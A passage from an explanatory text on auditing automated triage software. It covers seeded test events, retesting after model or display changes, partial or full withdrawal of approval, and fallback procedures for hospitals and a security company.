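| Analysts open seeded events but dismiss them when the score is low | The score influences them too much | Change the display or show the score later |
| Analysts find fewer seeded events with the software than without it | The software does more harm than good | Withdraw it |

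The last comparison requires some shifts without the software. Analysts on those shifts should review the same number of events, chosen by an older method. As in a joint test, the company should weight the seeded events to match the mix of real ones.

The company needs a new sample after a change to the model, and a new joint test after a change to the display. If engineers retrain the model on hidden events that revealed a blind spot, the new version will probably score those events correctly, but that wouldn't show that it can find others of the same kind. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make it a condition of any valid audit that data used to design a filter can't also be used to certify it.

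Withdrawal can be partial. EU rules for airport security equipment, such as explosive detectors, allow the European Commission to suspend a product's approval without notice if it learns that the product doesn't meet its standard. Airports then can't install more units, and those already in use need extra safeguards where appropriate. If the Commission withdraws approval completely, airports have to stop using the product. A hospital could similarly turn off the marks for one type of bleed while keeping the rest, or require a second reader until the supplier fixes the problem.

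Some results justify stopping use of the system at once, such as repeated serious misses of a kind that the organisation can't separate out and check by hand. The organisation then needs another way to do the work. A hospital can go back to reading its 200 scans in order of arrival, if its radiologists have kept up their skills. The security company can't review 10,000 events a day by hand, so it should keep an earlier model or a set of simple rules ready to take over.
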